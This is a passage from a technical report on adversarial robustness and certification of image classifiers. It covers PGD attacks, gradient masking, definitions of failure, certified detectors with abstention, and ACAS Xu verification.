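After these tests, the group invited others to find stronger attacks. *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) released a network's training code and architecture but kept its weights secret. It also published a digital fingerprint of the weights file, so anyone could check later that the group had not swapped the network. *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) did the same. Both contests began with transfer attacks, and the group released the weights later that year. The table gives the accuracy under attack in the paper's tests and in the challenges.

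| Test | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper: unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Paper: best transfer attack | 95.4% | 64.2% |
| Paper: one gradient step, weights known | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| Paper: strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Challenge: best attack while the weights were secret | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| Challenge: best first-day PGD entry after their release | 89.62% | 47.04% |
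| Challenge: later attacks | 88.00% (2021) | 43.99% (2020) |

On MNIST, nearly four years of new attacks lowered the accuracy by 1.62 percentage points, or 162 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10 it fell by 3.05 points, partly because later attacks added restarts, which the first entry did not use. These two networks were about as robust to known attacks as their makers had reported, although the CIFAR-10 network failed on more than half of the images under attack. Defensive distillation, by contrast, had lost nearly all its robustness to the first attack designed for it.

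### The analogy with cryptography

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustered losses that no other gradient attack does much better than PGD. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD withstands every first-order adversary. They compared this adversary to the polynomially bounded adversary of cryptography, whose computing time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the key. They preferred to limit the attacker to gradient methods rather than limit its computing time, because nearly everyone in the field solves machine-learning problems with gradient methods and researchers did not yet understand how hard many of those problems are.

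Unlike cryptography, which limits the attacker's resources but allows any method, the 2017 proposal limits only the method. Taken literally, it includes an attacker with unlimited random restarts, who would eventually land inside almost any region of adversarial examples. The conjecture therefore only makes sense for some realistic number of steps, which the paper does not state.

A more serious difference is that cryptographers often prove security by reduction, showing that anyone who could break the system could also solve a problem that mathematicians have long studied without finding a fast method. In the system Michael Rabin published in 1979, for example, a general method for reading messages without the key would also give a fast way to factor large numbers. The conjecture about PGD has no such reduction to support it, so a better attack on the network would show only that the network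 was less robust than people thought.

Encryption also lets the defender increase the security margin by lengthening the key. Each added bit doubles the work of guessing the key but adds almost no work for the defender. Larger networks were more robust in the 2017 experiments, but no known formula relates a network's size to the attacker's work. One of the most computationally intensive attacks on the MNIST network took only 1.8 million gradient steps per image, or about 2²¹, compared with the 2¹²⁸ guesses needed to find a modern key.

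Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that other gradient attacks will do about as well as PGD. PGD succeeded on more than half of the CIFAR-10 images, and a cipher that a published attack could break half the time would be unusable.

### How well gradient search works

On the toy network of Carlini, Katz and colleagues, a leading gradient attack other than PGD often missed adversarial examples much nearer than the ones it found. PGD can also miss adversarial examples, even on a very simple classifier. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier with one input number and three categories, where each category's score is a linear function of the input. Moving the input to the right raises the score of one wrong category, but never enough for it to win. Moving it to the left lets the other wrong category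 win. PGD follows whichever wrong score is higher at its starting point, so from a random start it goes the wrong way half the time. Two random starts find the adversarial example with probability 75%. An attack that tries each wrong category in turn always finds it.

Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a million random linear classifiers of this kind. When an adversarial example existed, PGD with two starts found one 96.16% of the time, but only 92.39% of the time when just one wrong category was within reach. With more categories, PGD also did worse when fewer wrong ones were within reach, as happens with a good classifier. They proved that trying each wrong category in turn always finds the best attack on a linear classifier. They have no such proof for deep networks, where they could construct some cases that favored PGD and others that favored trying each category.

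The clustered losses of 2017 may also have been less informative than they seemed. In *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found that random starting points that look different as images give almost the same scores. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the scores at two such points was 0.38, and the gradients there pointed in nearly the same direction, so many restarts can add little to a single run. When they moved each starting point to change the scores in a random direction, the average distance rose to 6.41. On one test image, most ordinary runs of PGD failed, but runs from the new starting points found adversarial examples.

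They then attacked six published defences. Compared with ordinary restarts, the new starting points lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point for one defence and by 17 points for another. The second defence's accuracy was 59.69% after a single run of PGD, 56.49% after ordinary restarts and 39.52% after the new attack. A tight cluster of losses may therefore mean either that the peaks are equally high or that the starting points were too similar.

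For the two challenge networks, the improvement was much smaller. With the same settings for both attacks, the new starting points lowered accuracy by 0.25 points on MNIST and 1.7 points on CIFAR-10. Gowal and colleagues also tuned ordinary PGD and ran it with 1,800 restarts of 1,000 steps each, which brought the MNIST network down to 88.21%, close to the final record of 88.00%. So the conjecture held up fairly well for the networks that inspired it, provided that the attacker tuned PGD carefully and ran it for a long time. PGD had been a weaker test with its common default settings, which Gowal and colleagues found suboptimal on every dataset and model they tried.

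Some theory supports the idea that gradient search works. Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, proved that it quickly gets close to a local peak, with high probability, in a network with one hidden layer. The weights must be random, as they are before training, and the ℓ2 radius must be small. The layer's width must also grow at least in proportion to d^{5/2} for an input of d numbers. For an MNIST image, d^{5/2} is about 17 million. The theorem does not cover trained networks or establish whether the peak is the highest one.

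### Masked gradients

Gradient attacks can also fail because a network masks its gradients, meaning that the gradients do not show which changes to the input would raise the loss. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 masks gradients because a tiny change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the gradient is almost always zero. Random noise can mask gradients too, and so can scores so extreme that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, as happened with defensive distillation.

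Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that seven of nine recent defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof relied on masked gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. To get a usable gradient through a step such as rounding, the attacker computes it as if the step were a similar smooth function. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. As Deng and colleagues note, the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues withstood these attacks.

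Because of masking, the conjecture can be true of a network that is not secure. If a network's gradients are useless to an attacker, every first-order adversary will do about as badly as PGD, as the conjecture predicts. But the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who doesn't use gradients may find them easily. This is roughly what happened to the 2017 MNIST network when Schott and colleagues measured changes to the input in the ℓ2 norm. According to Tashiro and colleagues, a later version of the 2017 paper acknowledged that masking could make the network look more robust in that norm than it was.

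There is less reason to suspect masking in the ℓ∞ norm, for which the network was trained. A January 2020 entry on the challenge's leaderboard used Square Attack, a random search that needs the network's scores but not its gradients. It reduced accuracy to 88.25%, within a quarter of a point of the best result. Because Square Attack and the gradient attacks work differently, their similar results are better evidence against masking than more restarts of PGD would be.

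### Do strong attacks still overstate robustness?

A defence can mask its gradients in ways that no standard attack is designed to handle, so evaluators now also use adaptive attacks, which they design using knowledge of the particular defence. AutoAttack is not adaptive, but it guards against masking by including an attack that does not use gradients.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test, and its maintainers welcome adaptive attacks as a complement. It restricts entries to networks that make no random choices and do not solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. The maintainers explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust.

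RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard gives each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. In April 2026 the two figures still differed for some of the leading entries. MeanSparse, a 2024 defence that simplifies a network's internal signals after training, had an accuracy of 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under an attack that repairs the gradient. Another entry, which combines two networks, had an accuracy of 70.08% under AutoAttack but 69.71% under an adaptive attack that its designers ran.

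MeanSparse also appears on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories, as does the same network without it. Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to raise accuracy from 42.67% to 44.78%. Under the best attacks known, the original network kept 42.66% and the version with MeanSparse only 42.25%. RobustBench flags entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable, but it did not flag this one. These errors are far smaller than those of 2018, but large enough to reverse the order of two defences.

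## Whether the promise is the same label, the right label or a refusal

A guarantee must also state what counts as a failure. If an attacker changes an input x to x′, we can only call the classifier's label for x′ a failure by comparing it with something. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) describes three comparisons that researchers have used. Below, h(x) is the label the classifier gives to x, and c(x) is the true label.

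- Prediction change, h(x′) ≠ h(x): the classifier labels the altered input differently from the original.
- Corrupted instance, h(x′) ≠ c(x): the label differs from the true label of the original.
- Error region, h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the label differs from the true label of the altered input itself.

### Three kinds of failure on a line

Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true label is "positive" at 0 and above and "negative" below 0, and an attacker can move any input by up to 0.1. If the attacker moves 0.05 to −0.05, a perfect classifier changes its answer from "positive" to "negative". This is a prediction change, and also a corrupted-instance failure because the new answer doesn't match the original input's true label. But −0.05 is negative, so the classifier's new answer is correct.

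The table gives the share of inputs at which the attacker can cause each kind of failure.

| Classifier | Errors without an attack | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, switches at 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Switches at 0.02 | 1% | 10% | 10% | 11% |
| Always answers "positive" | 50% | 0% | 50% | 55% |

A classifier that always gives the same answer never changes its prediction, but it is wrong on half the line. The classifier that switches at 0.02 is almost perfect, but an attacker can push 11% of inputs into the narrow band where it errs. A perfect classifier would have no such band, which is why some proofs that robust classification is impossible hold under one definition of robustness and fail under another.

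All three definitions agree if the classifier labels the original correctly and no allowed change alters the true label. The min-max formula of Mądry and colleagues compares the prediction for the changed input with the original's label, so it uses the corrupted-instance definition. A certificate alone guarantees only that the prediction won't change. Certified accuracy is stricter because it counts only certified inputs that the network labels correctly.

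The definitions can give very different results when an allowed change can alter the true label. Diochnos and colleagues studied a task in which each input is a list of on/off features, and the true label is "yes" only if every feature in a certain subset is on. Suppose there are 100 features and the subset contains 20, but a learning algorithm wrongly learns a rule that requires all 100 to be on. Only about one random input in a million is a "yes", so this can easily happen with an algorithm that starts by requiring every feature and drops a requirement only when given a "yes" example without that feature.

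The learned rule is almost perfectly accurate on random inputs. An attacker needs about 50 changes on average to alter its answer, since about half of the 100 features are off. But the attacker can make the answer wrong with about 10 changes, by turning on whichever of the 20 features are off. The true label is then "yes", while the learned rule still answers "no". If "yes" means that a file is malicious, the detector now passes a malicious file.

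Security usually requires the error-region definition, because what matters is whether the system is wrong about the input it receives. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) note in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* that researchers usually can't measure this because they have no true labels for altered inputs, which are too numerous for people to label. They therefore use the corrupted-instance definition, which needs only the original input's label. This is a good substitute as long as the perturbation set is small enough that the true label stays the same.

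### Networks that are too stable

If the true label changes somewhere inside a perturbation set, a network that gives the same label throughout the set must be wrong on part of it. In 2019, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to such errors, called invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the true label changes but the network's answer doesn't. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives constructions and experiments in which defending a model against ordinary adversarial examples, which change its answer but not the true label, makes it more vulnerable to invariance-based ones.

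For example, suppose the data on the line contain only two inputs, −1 and 0.2, and the designer asks for robustness to moves of up to 0.5. The perfect classifier fails because an attacker can move 0.2 to the negative side. A classifier that switches at −0.4 passes, since it labels everything within 0.5 of 0.2 as positive and everything within 0.5 of −1 as negative. But it mislabels every number between −0.4 and 0. Training for robustness has moved the boundary away from the right place, and testing can't detect the error because the test set contains no inputs in that range.

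*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports an experiment in which researchers altered MNIST digits, some with a program and some by hand, trying to turn each into a different digit while keeping every pixel within 0.4 of its original value. Forty people labelled the results, and a label counted only if 70% of them agreed on it. A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at that radius agreed with the human labels on 63% of the images altered by the program and only 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates were mathematically correct, but they guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same over a region in which people saw more than one digit.

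These images were deliberately difficult, and a radius of 0.4 is close to the 0.5 at which an attacker can turn every image grey. A defender might even argue that the network was right, because rounding each pixel to black or white usually recovers the original digit even after a change of 0.4. The original's label is the right answer if the task is to read what somebody wrote on a form before it was smudged. But if uploaded pictures are being blocked because of what people will see in them, the right answer depends on how the altered picture looks.

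A smaller radius makes this kind of error less common, but some images need a much smaller perturbation than others to change their true label. A single radius for the whole test set may therefore be too large for an ambiguous digit and needlessly small for a clear one.

### Certificates for wrong labels

Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that a certified input may have the right label or the wrong one, so a certificate does not show whether someone has already attacked the input. Their example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives one fixed label with probability 0.75. Under randomized smoothing with noise of standard deviation σ, every input gets a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.75), or about 0.67σ.

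Certified wrong labels are also common in practice. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested randomized smoothing on ImageNet in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* At an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, the method certified 70.1% of images, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly labelled, so about a fifth of the certificates were for wrong labels. At a radius of 0.75, the figures were 45.5% and 41.1%, so about a tenth were. Certified accuracy leaves out these cases, but calculating it requires the true labels, which researchers have for their test images and a deployed system does not have for its inputs.

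Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate provides no inherent security and can even help an attacker, because the radius shows where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker who has the weights can compute the radius anyway, so secrecy would mainly hinder attackers who can only query the model.

Their conclusion is too strong if the attacker's budget is known. In the setting that Zargarbashi and colleagues describe, the system runs the certificate on the input it receives, which may already have been altered, and abstains if the certificate fails. If the system receives x′ and certifies its label at radius r, the network would have given the same label to the original x, provided x is within r of x′. The certificate doesn't show whether an attack took place, but it guarantees that no attack within the budget changed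 the label.

This argument does not show that the label is correct, because the network might have misclassified the original too. It also applies only if there was an original nearby. The unconstrained attackers described by Gilmer and colleagues can create an input from scratch, in which case the certificate rules out nothing of interest.

### Checking the changes in reverse

With norm balls, it makes no difference whether the certificate starts from the original or the received input, because if x′ is within r of x, then x is within r of x′. Other perturbation sets lack this symmetry. If an attacker can insert words into a message but cannot delete any, the defender has to consider what the received message would have been without some of its words. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the set of possible originals the inverse ball:

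$$\mathcal{B}^{-1}(x')=\{x : x'\in\mathcal{B}(x)\},$$

where 𝓑(x) is the set of inputs that an attacker can produce from x.

For example, an attacker might insert one word into "free prize inside" to produce "free raffle prize inside". A certificate for insertions into the received message would cover only longer messages, not the original. A certificate for single deletions covers "free prize inside" and three other shortened messages. The inverse ball can also be much smaller than the attacker's set. A 100-word message has at most 100 versions with one word missing, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about five million ways to insert one.

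The number of votes a certificate needs also depends on whether it starts from the original file or the received one. In the earlier malware example, random deletion removed all 50 inserted bytes from 60.5% of the copies, so "malicious" needed about 83% of the votes on the original file. A defender who starts from the received file must show that the original also had a majority for "malicious". The inserted bytes could have produced a "malicious" vote on every one of the other 39.5% of copies, so "malicious" needs 39.5% plus half of 60.5%, or about 70%, of the votes on the received file.

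### Refusing to answer

A system that can abstain may give a right label, a wrong label or no label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines such a system as robust if it labels the original input correctly and, for every altered version, either gives the same label or refuses. Refusing the original counts as a failure, since otherwise a system could be perfectly robust by refusing everything.

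On the line, the perfect classifier without refusals keeps the original input's label for 90% of inputs when an attacker can move them by up to 0.1. If it refuses every input less than 0.1 from zero, the attacker has to cross the whole refusal zone to get a wrong answer. For the same 90% of inputs, it then answers correctly or refuses even when the attacker can move them by just under 0.2, which is roughly double the original radius. But an attacker who can move inputs by up to 0.1 can now make the classifier refuse 20% of them, compared with 10% when nobody attacks. This may be a serious problem if people need the service to keep running.

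Tramèr proved that this factor of two holds in general. One can turn any classifier that is robust at radius ε/2 into a system with refusals that is robust at radius ε. The system refuses whenever the classifier labels some point within ε/2 of the received input differently from the input itself. Suppose an attacker moves an input by ε. The point halfway between the original and altered inputs is within ε/2 of the original, so the classifier labels it correctly. That point is also within ε/2 of the altered input, so if the classifier labels the altered input incorrectly, the two labels differ and the system refuses.

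The reverse construction turns a detector that is robust at radius ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the received input, and if it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it refuses, search within ε/2 of the received input for a point that the detector does accept.
3. Use the detector's label for that point, or guess if there is no such point.

If the attacker has moved the original by at most ε/2, the search region contains the original, which the detector accepts. Every point in the region is within ε of the original, so the detector labels each one correctly or refuses it, and the search therefore finds the right label. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

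The search is usually too slow for a real system, but the theorem can be used to check whether published results are plausible. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, Miller and colleagues reported figures in 2019 that imply at least 75% robust accuracy with refusals on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9. If so, the theorem gives a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a radius of 1.45, where the best known classifier had only 30%. Raghuram and colleagues reported good detection on MNIST in 2021 at an ℓ2 radius of 8.9. This is much larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can replace one real digit with another.

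The detection results could still be correct despite this comparison, since a slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one. Tramèr doubts this because the main limit on robust classifiers seems to be data, not computing power. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but does much worse on new ones. Most of the papers also tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and later attacks broke several of them. The theorem does not apply to every kind of attack, because its proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of a patch's size does not obey it.

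Certified results are consistent with the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier Tramèr considered had a certified accuracy of 39% at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255. With both radii doubled, to 8/255 for the classifier and 16/255 for the detector, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. Allowing refusal therefore gave about twice the radius at nearly the same accuracy, but only if refusing an altered input counts as a success.

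### The price of refusing every attack

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, developed a faster certified detector. It uses a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how quickly the network's scores can change as the input changes. If an attack within radius ε changes the label from "truck" to "airplane", "airplane" was not the leading category before the attack, so its lead afterwards can be at most a fixed multiple of Lε. The system can therefore catch every label-changing attack within the radius by refusing all inputs whose leading category is ahead by no more than that amount.

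However, the system also refuses ordinary inputs with a small lead. Good bounds on L exist for specially designed networks, but for most networks the known bounds are so large that the system would refuse nearly every input. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate L near each input, which reduces unnecessary refusals but proves the guarantee only when the estimate is high enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors refused every adversarial example tested within the radius, but only 62% to 82% of those examples met the condition for a proof.

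Even with a local estimate, a detector can refuse many unaltered images. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, one detector refused 93.6% of them on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, though adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%. On a larger ImageNet network, at a radius of only 0.1, Zhang and colleagues' method refused 3.6%. They suggest sending refused inputs to a human reviewer, asking for a second proof of identity or bringing a self-driving car to a safe stop. A reviewer may be able to handle 3.6% of uploads, but a self-driving car would be impractical if it stopped for a third of road signs.

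Some certified detectors come with the opposite guarantee. Shumailov and colleagues guarantee that their detector flags only adversarial inputs, though it may miss some attacks. This suits a service that punishes users for attempted attacks, because a false alarm would punish an innocent user. A door lock needs the guarantee that Zhang and colleagues sought, because one missed attack may let in a burglar.

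### Protecting against some errors only

A guarantee can also cover just one category. Spammers try to make spam look harmless but have no reason to make a harmless message look like spam. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) therefore certifies only the sensitive category, such as spam or malware. The monotone detectors described earlier also protect one category, but only against added features. The newer method covers any change within a norm ball, including changes to existing features.

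In the simplest version, the network computes a score g(x) and labels the input "spam" if the score is above zero. The designers choose the network's structure so that g is convex, meaning that its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes. If an input has a score of 2 and the gradient there has ℓ2 length 4, the tangent plane falls by at most 4 for each unit of ℓ2 distance. The score therefore stays above zero for every change shorter than 2/4 = 0.5. The calculation is fast because it needs only the score and gradient at one point. The method can't certify messages labeled harmless, because a tangent plane limits how far the score can fall but not how far it can rise.

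A one-sided guarantee is easy to inflate by adding a constant to every score, which makes spam harder to disguise but also sends more harmless messages to the spam folder. If the constant is large enough, the network labels everything as spam, and its certified radius for spam becomes infinite. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore compare methods with each network set to be equally accurate on unaltered inputs from both categories. A buyer should ask for the accuracy on harmless messages as well as the certified accuracy on spam.

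When a classifier has more than two categories, its designer can list the serious mistakes and require protection only against those. For a traffic-sign reader, the list might include mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit but not mistaking one parking sign for another. An ordinary certificate requires the right category to outscore every other category throughout the perturbation set, whereas this certificate requires it to outscore only the categories that would be listed mistakes. On the same network, exact verification can certify at least as many inputs under this weaker requirement, and usually more. The certificate does not prevent an attacker from causing mistakes that the designer left off the list.

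## Which inputs the guarantee covers, and with what probability

After defining what counts as a failure, a designer must decide which inputs the guarantee covers. It may cover one photograph, most photographs from some source, every input in a region specified in advance, or every possible input. These guarantees differ in where "for all" and "with probability" appear in their statements.

| Scope | The promise |
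|---|---|
| One input | For all x′ within ε of this particular x, the label of x′ is the label of x |
| A distribution | With probability at least p over a random draw of x from 𝒟, for all x′ within ε of x, the label of x′ is the right label of x |
| A region | For all x in a set R, written down in advance, the output obeys a stated rule |
| The whole input space | For all x₁ and x₂ within ε of each other, the labels agree or the system refuses at least one of the two inputs |

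A certificate covers one input. Certified accuracy estimates, from below, the probability p in the guarantee for a distribution. That guarantee assumes x is drawn at random, so it weakens if an attacker chooses x. Guarantees for a region or for the whole input space don't depend on a random draw, so it doesn't matter who chooses the input.

### Why every classifier changes its label somewhere

The guarantee for the whole input space allows refusals because, without them, only a classifier that gives every image the same label can satisfy it. Suppose a classifier gives the same label to any two images within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 of each other, and that it labels one picture "truck" and another "airplane". We can fade the first picture into the second in 32 steps, none of which changes any pixel by more than 8/255. No step can change the label, so the classifier must label the second picture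 "truck" too, which is a contradiction.

The argument works whenever a series of steps, each no longer than ε, can link any two inputs. This is true of any connected space, including the set of all possible images, although most of those images look like noise.

A classifier could still be robust at every real photograph. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove that two inputs with different labels can both be robust at radius ε only if they are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the point halfway between them would be within ε of both and would need both labels. So if real photographs of trucks and airplanes are far enough apart, the label can change in the empty space between them.

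### A band of refusals

Leino and colleagues restore the guarantee over the whole input space by having the classifier refuse to answer in a band at least ε wide between any two categories. As with the refusal zone on the line, no allowed change can move an input across this band.

Like the detector of Zhang and colleagues, their construction uses Lipschitz constants, but each constant K, one per category, holds over the whole input space. The system gives the leading category j as its label only if, for every other category i,

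$$\text{score}_j-\text{score}_i>(K_i+K_j)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

Suppose "truck" leads "airplane" by 0.7, both values of K are 2, and ε is 0.5. The system refuses because the lead would have to exceed 1. When the lead is large enough, no change of up to ε/2 can alter the label, so any two inputs that the system labels differently are more than ε apart.

A system that refuses every input also satisfies the guarantee, so the guarantee is useful only alongside an accuracy figure. On CIFAR-10, one network labelled 77.0% of test images correctly before refusals. When the system refused every image that it could not certify at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, it labelled only 58.4% correctly, so it refused about a quarter of the images it would have got right. These refusals made it globally robust at twice that radius, 72/255.

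The guarantee covers inputs that an attacker builds from scratch, but it doesn't require their labels to make sense. The system may label a picture of noise "truck", as long as it labels every picture within ε of it "truck" or refuses to classify it.

An older definition applies to scores instead of labels. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call a network globally robust if moving any input by at most δ changes each output score by at most a stated amount. The fading argument does not rule out this property, because many small changes in the scores can add up to a change of label. To check the property, they compared two copies of the network on two inputs at once, which doubled the size of the problem, and succeeded only on small networks.

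### A region fixed in advance: aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues had more success with regions. They studied networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 megabytes.

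Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. Which network is used depends on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the designers used nine values. The network scores five possible advisories, "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

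Earlier safety checks on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. However many encounters a tester simulates, there are infinitely many others between them. Katz and colleagues instead wrote down rules for whole regions. One of them requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In numbers, the rule covers every input with

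- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- a direction within 0.06 radians, or about 3.4 degrees, of straight ahead;
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly head-on;
- a speed of at least 980 feet per second for the aircraft and 960 for the intruder.

A solver proved the rule for all 42 networks to which the rule applied. The other three networks handle cases where the last advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least a minute.

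Such a guarantee is possible because each input variable has a meaning. An engineer can describe "directly ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities and specify the right advice for every encounter that satisfies them, including encounters nobody has recorded. No short list of inequalities on pixels describes the photographs that show a stop sign, so the designer of an image classifier usually has to start from examples and can only specify regions around each of them.

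A proof for a region guarantees only that the network follows the rule there. At the speeds above, the two aircraft close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second, and a strong turn changes the heading by only three degrees per second, so the rule does not establish that the aircraft will miss each other. Katz and colleagues left to later work whether following the advice prevents collisions. Another rule, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, was false for 35 of 36 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice.

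Large regions can also be too hard to check. Researchers tried to prove that one network, used when vertical separation is large, never advises a strong turn, whatever the angle, at distances up to 60,760 feet, but the solver ran out of time. For another network, the solver found an input that broke a rule. This confirmed a fault already seen in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

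Local robustness would have been a poor substitute for these rules, because advice has to change somewhere as an intruder moves, and a change near an arbitrary input need not be a fault. Katz and colleagues tested one network around five arbitrary inputs and found that the advice changed within a radius of 0.05 for two of them.

### What certified accuracy means to an attacker

For image classifiers, the usual guarantee is an average over a distribution of images. If a network has a certified accuracy of 60% on 10,000 randomly sampled test images, the margin of error is about one percentage point at 95% confidence. The accuracy must be measured on images that were not used in training. Wang and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network whose robust accuracy was 97% on its training images but 47% on test images.

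The 60% is the chance that one randomly drawn input is safe. An attacker who can try five independent inputs meets at least one that is uncertified or misclassified with probability

$$1-0.6^5\approx 92\%.$$

This is an upper bound on the attacker's chance of success, because some uncertified inputs are robust and the attacker may fail to find an adversarial example near those that aren't. If the true robust accuracy were 70%, the chance that at least one of the five inputs is vulnerable would be 83%.

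| Certified accuracy | Upper bound, 1 input | Upper bound, 5 inputs | Upper bound, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 95.62% | 4.4% | 20% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

The middle row uses the exact result for MNIST from the start of this report. To keep the bound below 1% for an attacker with a thousand inputs, a network would need a certified accuracy of about 99.999%. A test set of 10,000 images is too small to establish this accuracy. Even if the network passed on every image, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%.

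These calculations assume that the attacker draws inputs at random. An attacker who has the weights can run the certification method in private and keep only the inputs that fail. At 60% certified accuracy, this takes two or three tries on average, and the defender sees none of them. Certified accuracy below 100% therefore puts no limit on this attacker's success. Gilmer and colleagues describe such an attacker, a "content troll", who can start from any objectionable picture and needs to get only one onto a social media service.

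An attacker may not need to alter an input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits an ordinary input and hopes the classifier gets it wrong, or keeps trying others until it does. Every defence in their survey was vulnerable to this because all of them made some errors on unaltered inputs. They also collected examples from Twitter of people fooling a phone app that recognizes hot dogs with pictures of other objects, including a granola bar and a traffic cone.

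Training for robustness can make this attack easier. In CIFAR-10 tests by Leino and colleagues, an ordinary network correctly classified 85.7% of unaltered images, and their robust network without refusals correctly classified 77.0%. At these accuracies, the chance that the network misclassifies at least one of five random images rises from 54% to 73%.

Ian Goodfellow, giving his own view in the same paper, argues that a designer should choose between such networks by estimating how often an attacker will be present. PGD reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 31.9% and the robust network's to 69.2%. The robust network makes fewer errors overall if at least 19% of inputs come from that attacker. This is a sensible way to compare average harm, but it suits a door lock less well, because the harm there depends on whether any attack succeeds.

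Certified accuracy also changes when the data change. A network might certify most photographs taken during the day but few taken at night, so its certified accuracy would fall in winter, when nights are longer. The certificates computed for new inputs would still be valid, but fewer inputs would get one. An attacker who chooses the starting input causes the same kind of shift on purpose.

### Robustness to most changes

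Some researchers have relaxed the "for all" that applies to the altered versions of an input. In the measure of Wang and colleagues, a random process alters the input instead of an attacker. With F(x′) as the label the network gives to x′, the two error rates are

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in\mathcal{B}(x)}\mathbf{1}\{F(x')\neq y\}\Big]\quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{F(x')\neq y\}\big],$$

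where **1** is one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. The first counts an input as a failure if any allowed change causes an error. The second counts the share of random changes that do.

When nobody is attacking, accuracy under random changes can be a better measure than the share of inputs on which a network resists every allowed change. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that reads medical scans from hospitals with different equipment. One version resists every allowed change on 80% of scans, but random noise often causes errors on the rest. Another resists every change on far fewer scans but is right under 95% of random changes overall. If noise causes errors half the time on the first version's remaining 20%, that version misdiagnoses 10% of patients, compared with 5% for the second.

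The second measure can be almost worthless against an attacker. Consider a linear classifier for images of 784 pixels, in which raising a pixel by 0.1 moves the leading category's margin by 0.1, up for some pixels and down for others. If each pixel moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel, and the change in the margin has a standard deviation of only 2.8. With a margin of 14, only about three in ten million random changes would alter the classification. An attacker who chooses the direction for each pixel can reduce the margin by 78.4 with changes of the same size, and needs to change each pixel by only about 0.018 to eliminate a margin of 14.

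Wang and colleagues say that their measure is not a replacement for the adversarial one, but robustness under their measure is easier for networks to achieve. Training for it only requires adding random noise to the inputs and takes no more computation than ordinary training. Their bound on the gap between training and test performance grows with the logarithm of the network's size, while the bound for the adversarial measure grows with the square root.

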